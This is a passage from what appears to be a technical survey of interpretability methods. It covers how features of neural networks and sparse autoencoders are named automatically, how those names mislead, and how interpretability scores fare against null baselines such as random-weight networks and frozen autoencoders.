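A few human labels help much more. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole and colleagues start with 40 labelled images and add 60 at a time until they have 340. Their model, VH-CBM, uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a concept in a new image from the labelled images closest to it in CLIP's space. The model relies on CLIP to place similar images near each other, but doesn't use CLIP's score for any phrase. It is less certain about images far from any labelled example, and this uncertainty determines which concepts people should label next. The table compares concept AUCs and adds a dataset of skin lesions.

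| Dataset | Share of images labelled | Best of three machine-labelled models | Ordinary bottleneck, 340 images | VH-CBM, 340 images | Ordinary bottleneck, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | 0.71% | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | 1.4% | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Skin lesions | 4.8% | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Birds | 7.0% | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

Even an ordinary bottleneck trained on 340 images predicted concepts more accurately than any machine-labelled model on three of the four datasets. The Gaussian process improved accuracy slightly on CelebA and much more on skin lesions and birds. Its probabilities were also better calibrated, with an error of 0.02 to 0.04, compared with 0.14 to 0.89 for the machine-labelled models.

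Labelling 340 bird images in full takes about 38,000 yes-or-no answers, and labelling all 4,800 training images would take more than half a million. For skin lesions, an expert has to give the answers.

Debole and colleagues did not measure leakage for VH-CBM, and better concept accuracy does not rule it out. On birds, VH-CBM had a task F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.69 for the ordinary bottleneck trained on every label, even though VH-CBM predicted the concepts less accurately. CLIP may provide better image features than the smaller network in the ordinary bottleneck, or VH-CBM's concept scores may leak information about the species beyond the concepts they are named for.

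## Naming discovered features, and how names mislead

Sparse autoencoders and matrix factorisation return numbered features without names, unlike the methods that start from words. A sparse autoencoder usually has too many features for people to name by hand, so researchers automate the naming.

### Three sources of names

In the earlier example, a network recognises camels partly by the sand around them. Suppose one of its features is active on any sandy ground, but nobody knows this yet.

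One option is to choose the best word from a fixed list. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, do this for neurons in image networks, using the 20,000 most common English words and a collection of unlabelled images. CLIP scores every word against every image, and they look for the word whose scores best match the neuron's activations. Cosine similarity worked poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron. A better measure uses the set B of images that activate it most, and picks the word t with the highest value of

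log p(t | B) − λ log p(t).

Here p(t | B) is the product of the probabilities that CLIP gives the word t for each image in B. The second term penalises words that fit almost any image, and the constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose B contains a camel on a dune and an empty dune. If CLIP gives "camel" probabilities of 0.6 and 0.02, and "desert" 0.3 and 0.6, the products are 0.012 and 0.18. If the two words are equally common, the name is "desert". Oikarinen and Weng's preferred version gives each image a weight instead of treating it as either in B or not.

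In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) need no images to name a feature. They train a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image vectors, so each feature's direction lies in the space CLIP uses for both images and text. They then choose the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to that direction. Suppose the sand feature came from CLIP and had the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the vectors for "camel", "desert" and "beach" were (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). The similarities would be 0.6, 0.96 and 0.8, so the name would again be "desert".

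Another option is to show a language model the strongest examples and ask what they have in common. In 2023, Bills and other researchers gave GPT-4 the five texts with a neuron's highest activations, along with each token's activation value, and asked it to describe what activates the neuron. They named about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL this way. A vision-language model can do the same for images. If the top pictures for the sand feature all show camels, it might write "camels in the desert".

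Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, name features in language models by their effect on the output. Their quicker method, VocabProj, computes

w = W_U LayerNorm(v),

where v is the feature's direction, LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step and W_U is the matrix that turns the final activation into a score for every token. The largest entries of w show which tokens the feature promotes. Their other method, TokenChange, holds the feature at a high value while the model reads 32 short texts, and lists the tokens whose scores change most. A language model then summarises the list. In an image classifier, we could amplify the sand feature and see which class scores rise. If these were camels and Gila monsters, the name might be "desert animals".

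"Desert", "camels in the desert" and "desert animals" are all reasonable names for the feature, but none would lead a reader to expect it to be active on an empty beach.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the input-based and output-based names of 100 features in Gemma 2 2B, using only names that had passed both input and output tests. The two names were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the output-based name was more general, and for another 23%, the names described different but compatible aspects of the feature. For example, one feature is active on text about business competition and promotes words about war, which together suggest phrases like "trade war". For the remaining 13%, the names had no clear relation.

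### Too broad or too narrow

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, audited 300 of the names GPT-4 gave to neurons in GPT-2 XL. They chose from the top 0.6% of names, where GPT-4 had used the name to predict the neuron's activations with a correlation of at least 0.8. For each name, they had another language model write sentences containing things the name covers. They also searched a large text corpus for phrases that activated the neuron and checked whether the name covered them.

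Only 64% of the phrases covered by GPT-4's names for neurons activated the named neuron, and the names covered only 50% of the phrases that activated it. For example, a neuron named for four-digit years was active for 1959 but not for 2003, so the name was too broad. The name was also too narrow, because the neuron was active in a sentence about revamping a website. The names were still informative, with an F1 score of 0.56 compared with zero for randomly assigned names.

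### True only of the strongest activations

Huang and colleagues explain how a bad name can get a high score. Suppose a neuron is active only for "2000", but its name is "the years 2000 and 2001". GPT-4's score used ten texts, five with the strongest activations and five random ones. The strongest texts all mention 2000, so the error can lower the score only if a random text mentions 2001. If one text in 1,000 mentions 2001, the chance that at least one of the five random texts does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

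The images that activate a feature most strongly can also be unusual examples of its concept. *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts* (Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature for pale staining in microscope slides of tissue. The feature may be most active on empty slides, which have hardly any stain but are not what a pathologist means by pale staining. Someone who saw only the top images might call the feature "blank slide".

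### True only of the texts searched

A name can fit all of a feature's strongest examples in one dataset but not those in another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) identified the sentences that most activated individual neurons in BERT, an early language model. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia passages began with dates of historical events, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and bags.

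Bolukbasi and colleagues then showed annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them how the sets had been chosen. Two annotators judged each set.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Furthest along a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| At random | 29 | 14% |

Neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across four collections of text. More troubling, random directions also showed clear patterns, so a clear pattern in the top examples isn't evidence that a direction is special. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction tend to share a subject. Each collection occupies a different region of BERT's representation space, so the subject changes with the collection.

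Some patterns hold across text collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted how often a word becomes steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation increases. This was true of 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single collection, but only 1.9% in all four, which is still far more than expected by chance. The study covers neurons and whole-sentence activations in one old model, so the figures may differ for sparse autoencoders, but checking a name on a second collection is easy.

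Researchers also call a feature "dead" when no text in a collection activates it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used their output methods to write new texts for dead features in Gemma 2 2B. These texts activated 62% of the dead features from the residual stream (the model's main running activation) and 9% of those from the MLP layers, which process each token separately. Only 12% of the activated features responded to a sentence written from their name, and for 73% the text that worked was a single token. These results are better evidence that the features can be active than that their names are right.

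### Several meanings under one name

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, studied features from transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but approximate an MLP layer's computation instead of reconstructing an activation. For each feature, they grouped the texts that activate it by which earlier parts of the model caused the activation. In Gemma 2 2B, features averaged 1.05 groups in the first layer and 4.5 in layer 7. A single short name for a feature with several groups will often leave some of them out.

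Golimblevskaia and colleagues have a language model describe each group separately and then combine the descriptions. The grouping sometimes splits one meaning across several groups, so the number of groups only approximates the number of meanings.

### The right word is missing

Methods that choose names from a fixed list of words always return one, even if none fits. Oikarinen and Weng measured this with neurons in a classifier's final layer, where the correct name is the class name. They used a text encoder to score the similarity between the chosen word and the class name, where 1 is a perfect match. The average similarity was 0.42 with a list of 3,000 words, 0.53 with 20,000 words, and 0.97 when the list consisted of the class names themselves.

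The matching therefore works well if the correct name is among the candidate words, at least for neurons that correspond to a class. For neurons in earlier layers, nobody knows which words to add to the candidates. Oikarinen and Weng also checked the names of 500 random neurons and found that 65.5% were a good match.

Rao and colleagues show that a feature's name depends on which words are in the list of possible names. Two of their features were both named "bridges", although one was active for arch bridges and the other for suspension bridges. Adding those phrases to the list gave each feature its own name. Removing "bridge" changed the names to "prague" and "lisbon", two cities with well-known bridges of these kinds. A user who saw "prague" might conclude that the network recognises the city.

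A low similarity score can be a sign that a name is inaccurate. In a user study, Rao and colleagues found that names were less accurate when the word's vector was further from the feature's direction.

### Right about inputs, wrong about effects

Golimblevskaia and colleagues describe a feature that is active on the word "on" and certain verbs, but mainly makes the model write phrases like "based on" and "the basis of". Someone who named it "the word 'on'" would predict many of its activations correctly but be surprised by the result of amplifying it.

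Huang and colleagues tested whether neurons have the effects their names imply by replacing a neuron's value with the value it takes on a different input. If a neuron represents the year, doing this while the model completes "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer to the year after the one in the other input. They found little or no evidence of such effects, even for the neurons whose names scored highest. But a model may spread a concept over many neurons, and then changing one would do little even if its name were right.

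Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the sources of names using two tests. In the input test, a language model writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the name passes if the feature's average activation is higher on the first five. In the output test, a language model reads three sets of texts, each produced by amplifying a different feature, and picks the set that matches the name. Chance accuracy on this test is 33%. The table shows the results for sparse autoencoder features from the MLP layers of Llama-3.1 8B.

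| Source of the name | Input test passed | Output test passed |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest examples | 56.4% | 49.6% |
| VocabProj | 20.2% | 48.2% |
| TokenChange | 25.4% | 53.1% |
| One name from strongest examples and TokenChange data | 65.8% | 48.9% |
| All three names joined together | 39.1% | 55.5% |

The output-based names were much worse at predicting activations and, in this case, hardly better at predicting effects. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that these names had a clearer advantage on the output test for some other models. Combining sources helped on both tests, but no combination was best at both.

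### Four measures that separate the failures

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) scores each name in four ways, so a low score also gives some idea of what went wrong.

| Measure | What they compare | A low score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Activations on texts written from the name and on random texts | The name is too vague or simply wrong |
| Responsiveness | Activations on real texts with and without the named concept | The concept's presence has little to do with the activation |
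| Purity | The same real texts, ranked by activation | Other things also activate the feature strongly |
| Faithfulness | The model's writing with the feature amplified and with it set to zero | The feature does not produce the named concept |

A language model writes the texts and judges whether the concept is present. Clarity and responsiveness both equal |2p − 1|, where p is the share of pairs in which the text with the concept has the higher activation. Purity is average precision. To calculate it, we rank the texts from strongest to weakest activation. At each text that shows the concept, we compute the share of texts up to and including that one that show it, and then we average these shares.

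Suppose a feature named "tennis" is also active on recipes. Among 100 texts, two recipes activate it most strongly, two texts about tennis come next, and the other 96 activate it far less. Each tennis text ranks above 96 of the 98 texts on other subjects, so responsiveness is 2 × 96/98 − 1 = 0.96. But the tennis texts rank third and fourth, so purity is only (1/3 + 2/4)/2 = 0.42. High responsiveness with low purity therefore suggests a feature with several meanings.

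Low clarity on its own suggests that a name is too broad. Puri and colleagues found a feature for the expression "under someone's belt" that had been named "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high because the name is close to the real concept. Clarity was low because a language model asked to write about belts will mostly write about clothing, which doesn't activate the feature.

Faithfulness is

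max(r_max − r₀, 0) / (1 − r₀),

where r₀ is the share of continuations that show the concept when the feature is set to zero, and r_max is the highest share at any of several strengths. If amplifying the tennis feature raises the share from 2% to 21%, faithfulness is 0.19/0.98 = 0.19. This measure can't detect a feature that suppresses a concept, and it doesn't check whether the amplified text still makes sense.

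The four measures can also miss a name that fits the feature only in the texts searched. Puri and colleagues took the texts for naming and testing from the same large collection, so a name based on a pattern peculiar to that collection could score well on responsiveness and purity. Clarity is more likely to expose the problem because it is tested on new texts written by a language model.

Their results for Gemma 2 2B help explain why naming remains difficult. Sparse autoencoder features had higher purity than neurons (0.69 against 0.61) but lower clarity (0.57 against 0.67). The features respond to fewer unrelated things, but often to something so specific that the name doesn't capture it. Increasing the dictionary from about 16,000 features to 65,000 lowered clarity further, to 0.46. Names based on the tokens a feature promotes had the highest faithfulness, at 0.29 against 0.21 for names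 based on the examples that activate it most strongly, but their clarity was only 0.38.

### Choosing and arranging the examples

Meissen and colleagues tested how the choice of examples affects names for image features. They gave GPT-4.1 images that activate a feature and images that don't, and asked it to name the feature. GPT-4.1 then used the name to predict which new images would activate the feature. They scored each name by the F1 of these predictions, where random answers would score about 50%. The images were computer-generated faces, tissue slides and satellite images.

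Going from one image of each kind to 24 raised the score for all three collections, from 48.2% to 60.9% for faces, from 64.3% to 68.1% for slides and from 63.4% to 69.7% for satellite images. For faces, putting the active images in one grid and the inactive ones in another scored higher (59.9%) than showing each image separately (56.1%). For the other two collections, showing images separately scored nearly two points higher than using grids. Meissen and colleagues suggest that a grid helps when the images line up, as faces do.

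Using only the most extreme examples never produced the best names. For faces, the best names came from images sampled from the top 20% of activations. For slides, it was better to sample from the top 60%, which scored 69.9%, compared with 63.6% for only the most extreme images. For satellite images, it was better to sample from the top 50%, which scored 71.2%, compared with 65.0%.

They also tried using a diffusion model to generate pairs of images intended to differ only in the feature, such as the same face with and without glasses. This should prevent the kind of mistake in the camel example, where the hump and the sand always appear together.

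| Inactive images shown | Faces | Faces, named by Qwen3-VL | Slides | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 52.9% | 67.8% | 67.3% |
| Random real images | 65.9% | 66.9% | 68.4% | 69.6% |
| Generated counterfactuals | 67.2% | 64.7% | 60.5% | 65.2% |

The generated pairs helped only for faces, and only when GPT-4.1 chose the names. With Qwen3-VL, a smaller model, random images worked better. Glasses are easy to remove from a face, but it's unclear what a satellite image of open water should look like without the water. Real images chosen for their similarity did worse than random ones in all three collections, perhaps because few real images differ in just one concept.

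The naming step is probably not the only reason that even the best of these names are far from perfect. Meissen and colleagues used directions trained on labelled face attributes, and generated names scored between 85.2% and 87.5%, compared with 88.2% for the true names. GPT-4.1 can therefore find a good name when a direction matches a familiar concept, but many discovered features may not match one closely enough for any short name to score as well.

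### Structured descriptions

Ordinary language adds errors of its own, because it is often vague or wordy. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, replace it with a small formal language. A *symbol* matches an exact string, a *lexeme* matches any form of a word, and a *field* matches anything in a category. A description can combine these or restrict them to a context. For example, a feature that is active on times followed by "p.m." becomes

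`[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`

These descriptions were about as accurate as ordinary ones for features in GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, and they were shorter, with a median length of 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for two standard methods. They were also more consistent. When Boggust and colleagues described the same feature from different samples of text, they got exactly the same description 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for the standard methods. Some of this consistency is expected because the formal language has fewer ways to express the same idea.

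In one study, 24 AI experts read feature descriptions and, for each, wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one similar phrase that shouldn't. The structured descriptions did at least as well as ordinary ones for 9 of the 12 features. Both kinds of description were already accurate for all 12 features, so the study tested how clearly the descriptions communicate, not how often they are right. One participant who read an ordinary description of hours "in the 'p.m.' format" left out "p.m.", while everyone who saw the structured version included it.

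A formal description can still be too broad. `[:field musician:]` describes a feature that is active on names like Taylor Swift, but wrongly suggests that the word "guitarist" would also activate it. For features with many unrelated meanings, the method tends to produce long lists of words and symbols that are unusable as names.

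## Scores for interpretability, and the null tests they fail

Researchers usually score feature names automatically and use the average to argue that one SAE or naming method is better than another. But an average of 0.84 means little unless we know what a meaningless feature, or a name chosen at random, would score.

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. The analysis found parts of the brain that appeared to predict the emotional content of the photographs, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar result for an untrained language model with random weights. A simple classifier could predict from the model's activations whether each of 300 sentences from film reviews was positive or negative.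 The paper proposes running the same analysis on a randomised network and treating the result as a null hypothesis that a finding about the trained network has to beat.

### The usual scores

In simulation scoring, which Bills and others introduced in 2023, a language model reads a feature's name and predicts its activation on every token of several texts. The score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations a and the predictions â, with the tokens of all the texts pooled:

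r = Σ (aᵢ − μ)(âᵢ − μ̂) / √[Σ (aᵢ − μ)² × Σ (âᵢ − μ̂)²],

where μ and μ̂ are the averages of a and â. A perfect prediction scores 1 and an unrelated one about 0.

Detection and fuzzing, which Paulo and others introduced in 2024, are cheaper because the language model only answers yes or no. In detection, it judges whether a text contains anything that fits the name. In fuzzing, some tokens are marked, and it judges whether those tokens fit. The marked tokens in an activating text are ones that activate the feature, while those in a non-activating text are arbitrary. A common measure for both tests is balanced accuracy:

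½ × (share of activating texts answered "yes" + share of other texts answered "no").

Answering "yes" every time gives 0.5, as does guessing.

In human ratings, people usually look at the images or texts that activate a feature most strongly and judge whether the feature's name fits each one. The score is the share that fit. It has no natural baseline, since the name "photograph" would score 100% for any feature of an image model. The feature itself may also be meaningless despite a high score, like the random directions that Bolukbasi and colleagues tested in BERT.

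### Names that are too broad or too narrow

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested whether 18 measures can detect a bad name for a neuron. They wrote each measure as a comparison between the neuron's activations and a set of concept labels, which show whether the name applies to each input. In one test, they started with the right name and deleted half of its labels at random, as if the name were too narrow. In another, they added as many wrong labels as there were right ones, as if it were too broad. The score should fall in both tests.

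The table shows how often it fell by more than 0.001, averaged over neurons from several vision and language models. To pass, a measure had to exceed 90% in both tests and in simulations with ideal neurons.

| Measure | Labels removed | Labels added | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation over all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Yes |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% | Yes |
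| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Overlap divided by union | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Share of top inputs that fit the name | 98.7% | 0% | No |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | No |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | No |
| Correlation over top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | No |
| Share of inputs fitting the name that activate the neuron | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |

The usual human rating corresponds to the share of top inputs that fit the name. It cannot detect a name that is too broad, because other inputs that fit the name don't affect it.

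Balanced accuracy fails mainly for rare concepts. Suppose a neuron is active on 10 of 10,000 texts, and a proposed name fits all 10 of those texts but also 10 others. The name covers every activating text and excludes 9,980 of the 9,990 others, so its balanced accuracy is 0.9995, while its F1 is only 0.67. This is a serious weakness because most SAE features are rare.

Correlation passes the null tests when it is computed over all inputs, but not when half the inputs are those that activate the neuron most strongly and the rest are random. Bills and others used this kind of sample for simulation scoring, which helps explain why Huang and colleagues found that some of the highest-scoring names from Bills and others were poor.

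Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the measures on neurons whose correct names they knew, such as those in a classifier's final layer. Correlation over all inputs was best at ranking correct names above wrong ones, with an average score of 0.88 out of 1. The share of top inputs that fit the name scored 0.67, and correlation over top and random inputs scored 0.66.

They describe passing the tests as necessary but not sufficient. The tests change the labels at random, whereas real naming errors follow a pattern. However, replacing the random additions with real broader categories gave nearly the same results. A measure that passes can still give a high score to a feature that reveals nothing about what the network has learned.

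### Scoring well without reading the name

A language model could also score well by exploiting clues in how the test was built. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) looked for such clues in fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features.

The number of marked tokens is one clue to whether a text is activating. In an activating text, the software marks only tokens that reach at least 30% of the text's highest activation. In a non-activating text, it marks as many tokens as the average number with any activation in the activating texts, rounded up. If a feature is active on four tokens in each activating text but only two reach the threshold, activating texts have two marks and non-activating texts have four, so we can tell them apart by counting.

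Across 1,001 stored tests of 500 GPT-2 features, activating texts had an average of 1.9 marks and non-activating texts had 3.6. A rule that uses only the number of marks, answering "yes" unless a text has the number used for non-activating texts, had a balanced accuracy of 0.969. The language models, which had read the features' names, scored 0.838.

This rule requires the number of marks used for non-activating texts. Another rule doesn't, and answers "yes" if a text has fewer marks than the highest count in the same test. On 500 new features, this second rule scored 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the language models. On 27 tests from Gemma 2 2B, it was unclear whether the rule did better. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them, and running a fixed version of the original software produced the same marks.

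There is a simple limit on how well any such rule can do. If TV is the total variation distance between the mark counts of the two kinds of text (the largest difference in probability they give to any set of counts), no rule that uses only the count can have a balanced accuracy above

½ × (1 + TV).

For example, if every non-activating text has four marks, 90% of activating texts have two, and the other 10% have four, TV is 0.9 and the best possible balanced accuracy is 0.95. If both kinds of text have the same distribution of counts, TV is 0 and counting marks is no better than guessing.

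An easy fix is to choose the marks in non-activating texts from the same distribution as in activating ones. When Chen did this, the counting rule's score fell to 0.499. The score of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original language models, changed by only 0.001, so the model probably hadn't been relying on the number of marks. The counting rule shows that a score of 0.838 on the original tests isn't enough to establish that the scorer used the names, but it doesn't show that the original score was undeserved.

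Simulation scoring has similar problems. Neuronpedia's stored excerpts are usually 17 tokens long and centred on the strongest activation. Predicting 1 for the middle token and 0 for the rest gives an average correlation of 0.73 without using the name.

When strongly activating texts are mixed with random ones, part of the score can also come from telling the texts apart. Suppose a feature's activations are 0, 0, 6 and 2 on the four tokens of one text and 0 on all four tokens of another. Predicting 1 throughout the first text and 0 throughout the second gives a correlation of 0.5, even though it doesn't identify which tokens matter. In a sample of 400 neurons from the data that Bills and others released, predicting each text's true average activation for all its tokens gave a correlation of 0.288, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. This rule can't be used in practice without knowing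 the activations, but it shows how large the effect can be.

Chen also ran a fairer test on 64-token excerpts in which the strongest activation could appear anywhere. Predicting the middle token now gave a correlation of 0.003. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, scored 0.331 with the right names and 0.013 with names shuffled between features. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 and 0.019 respectively. The names therefore contain information about activations that these models can use.

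These results don't show that published rankings of features or SAEs are wrong. For 49 features, Jev's scores on the original excerpts had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its scores on the fairer ones, and 0.51 with the scores from predicting the middle token. A preplanned test found no evidence that the position clue had distorted the ranking, but this test wasn't very sensitive. When Chen deliberately added a position clue to half of the features, the test detected the distortion in none of 200 trials.

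### Networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models that had learned nothing. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model
- the model before any training
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
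- the same, but keeping the trained vectors that represent individual tokens
- a control in which every occurrence of a token gets a new random vector, so that even the same word looks different each time

Llama 3.1 70B named 100 features from each SAE and took the fuzzing test. The random versions scored close to the trained one, especially for larger models, while the control scored near chance. An earlier study of one-layer models, however, had found that the scores did distinguish trained networks from random ones.

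The features of a random network still have meaning. Many respond to a single word, and a name such as "the word 'papers'" describes them accurately. A random network can preserve this information because multiplying by a random matrix W doesn't destroy a sparse code. If an activation is Dz, where z lists the strengths of a few active concepts, multiplying by W gives (WD)z. The directions change, but the same concepts are active with the same strengths. The high scores therefore show that the features are easy to describe, but not that the network learned them.

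Some of the names were also wrong. One feature in a randomised model was active on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark, but Llama described it as nouns for people or entities that possess something or have authority over it.

Heap and colleagues found that the entropy of a feature's activation across tokens does distinguish trained networks from random ones. If pᵢ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token i in its strongest examples, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. It is 0 for a feature that responds to one token and log 8 for one that responds equally to eight. Entropy increased in later layers of the trained models but stayed lower in the random ones. Only the trained model had features that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate names. The control, whose features make no sense, also had high entropy, so entropy alone doesn't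 measure quality.

Heap and colleagues' conclusion is about average scores, and their study covers only one family of language models. They don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones, and they mention earlier work on chess in which SAEs found much more structure in the trained networks.

### Sparse autoencoders with frozen parts

Another way to create a null is to keep the trained language model but limit what the SAE can learn. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) started parts of an SAE at random values and restricted how training could change them. In one version, the decoder, which contains the feature directions, is frozen. In another, each direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In the third, the encoder's directions are frozen, so training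 can change the encoder only by adjusting how strong a match a feature needs to become active.

The table compares BatchTopK SAEs trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with about 74,000 features. For the interpretability score, GPT-4o-mini named 200 features from each SAE and used each name to predict which of 100 texts activated the feature. Half the texts did, so guessing would score 0.5. Probing measures how well a single feature detects a concept such as positive sentiment, and guessing again scores 0.5. In the editing test, researchers replace some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model's output should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there.

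| SAE | Variance explained | Interpretability | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.57 | – | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | – | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues report that frozen SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. The frozen scores come from different SAEs depending on the measure, and no single frozen SAE did as well on all three. In the 30 comparisons run with three random seeds, the trained SAE explained significantly more variance every time, and was significantly better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. The frozen SAEs came close to the trained ones, but saying they "match" is too strong.

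The restricted decoder also has more freedom than it seems. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a random direction r is nearly at right angles to any given concept direction t. The restriction allows the direction 0.8r + 0.6t, whose cosine similarity with t is about 0.6. More importantly, the interpretability score depends on when a feature is active, which is determined by the encoder, and the encoder was free to learn. The SAE with a frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. The near tie in interpretability is therefore good evidence that this score can't be used to check whether the decoder directions, which steering relies on, are right. It is weaker evidence that features with random activation patterns look interpretable.

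### Planted features

Korznikov and colleagues also used artificial data, where they knew the true features. They generated 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation a sum of about 20 of them. They then trained four types of SAE with 3,200 features, about 20 of them active at a time, so both settings matched the data.

When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size, recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8.

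In a more realistic test, the most common direction appeared about once in 16 activations and the rarest about once in 300,000. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the directions and the others 7–9%. They mostly found the common ones, which is unsurprising, since missing a rare direction has little effect on the reconstruction error.

This shows clearly that good reconstruction isn't enough, but it's harder to tell what share of a real model's concepts an SAE finds. Unlike these directions, real concepts aren't independent of one another, and 32 random directions per dimension may be harder or easier to fit than a language model's concepts. TopK's advantage also didn't carry over to real activations, where frozen TopK SAEs were again competitive with trained ones.

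### Matching features to human labels

Comparing features with concept labels from people can give a score a firmer basis. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) does this for SAEs trained on image models. An SAE may split a concept such as "striped belly" across several features, so the paper's method, Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit (FBMP), can match a group of features to one concept.

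FBMP treats each feature as either on or off, and builds a group of features one at a time. It picks the feature that best matches the labelled images, sets aside the images this feature covers, and looks for the feature that best matches the rest. The group counts as active on an image if any of its features is active. FBMP stops when adding a feature no longer improves the group's F1, or when the group reaches a size limit, usually three.

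Suppose people labelled images 1 to 4 as showing a striped belly.

```
Feature   Active on      F1 with all labels   F1 with images 3 and 4
A         1, 2           0.67                 –
B         3, 4, 5, 6     0.50                 0.67
C         1, 2, 5        0.57                 0

A and C together:  1, 2, 5             F1 = 0.57
A and B together:  1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6    F1 = 0.80
```

FBMP picks A, then B. Choosing the two features with the best individual scores would give A and C, which is worse than A alone because C adds only an error.

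Larger dictionaries are more likely to produce a match by chance. Klotz and colleagues therefore build the null into their measure by subtracting the score that an untrained SAE gets from the same procedure.

A feature can still match a label because of something else in the picture. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect. In one set, a bird's breast might change from solid to spotted, while in another an object such as an umbrella disappears from a scene. They checked the edits with a classifier and by hand. The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score (TAPAScore) is

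Δ_add − Δ_rem,

where Δ_add is the average change in the features matched to the added property, and Δ_rem is the same for the removed property. Suppose there are 100 pairs in which solid breasts become spotted. If the group for "spotted" switches on in 40 pairs and off in 5, Δ_add is 0.35. If the group for "solid" switches off in 30 and on in 5, Δ_rem is −0.25, for a TAPAScore of 0.60.

Klotz and colleagues ran these measures on trained SAEs and on two nulls, an untrained SAE and random activations. The matching score was clearly lower for both nulls, and TAPAScore fell almost to zero. Three measures from earlier work were less reliable. The first, which tests whether a feature's top images resemble one another, hardly changed. The second, which is based on predicting attributes from features, failed on the bird photographs. The third, which compares which images are neighbours, was higher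 for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

The two new measures, the FBMP matching score and TAPAScore, can disagree. For TopK SAEs on birds, the matching score improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 features, while TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. Some of the better matches in the larger dictionaries were probably coincidences or reflected the context. For scenes, the two scores were almost uncorrelated across SAEs. Klotz and colleagues recommend using both measures and choosing medium-sized dictionaries.

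Both measures depend on concept labels, so a feature gets no credit for matching a concept that nobody annotated, such as the anglers' fingers in photographs of fish. TAPAScore tests how features respond to a change in the image, but it doesn't test whether the model uses them.

### Asking people at a lower cost

Human raters can judge neuron names without a prepared list of concepts. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses raters to estimate the correlation between a name and a neuron over all images, not just those that activate the neuron most strongly. Having three people rate every image for one name would cost about $600, so the estimate has to come from a sample.

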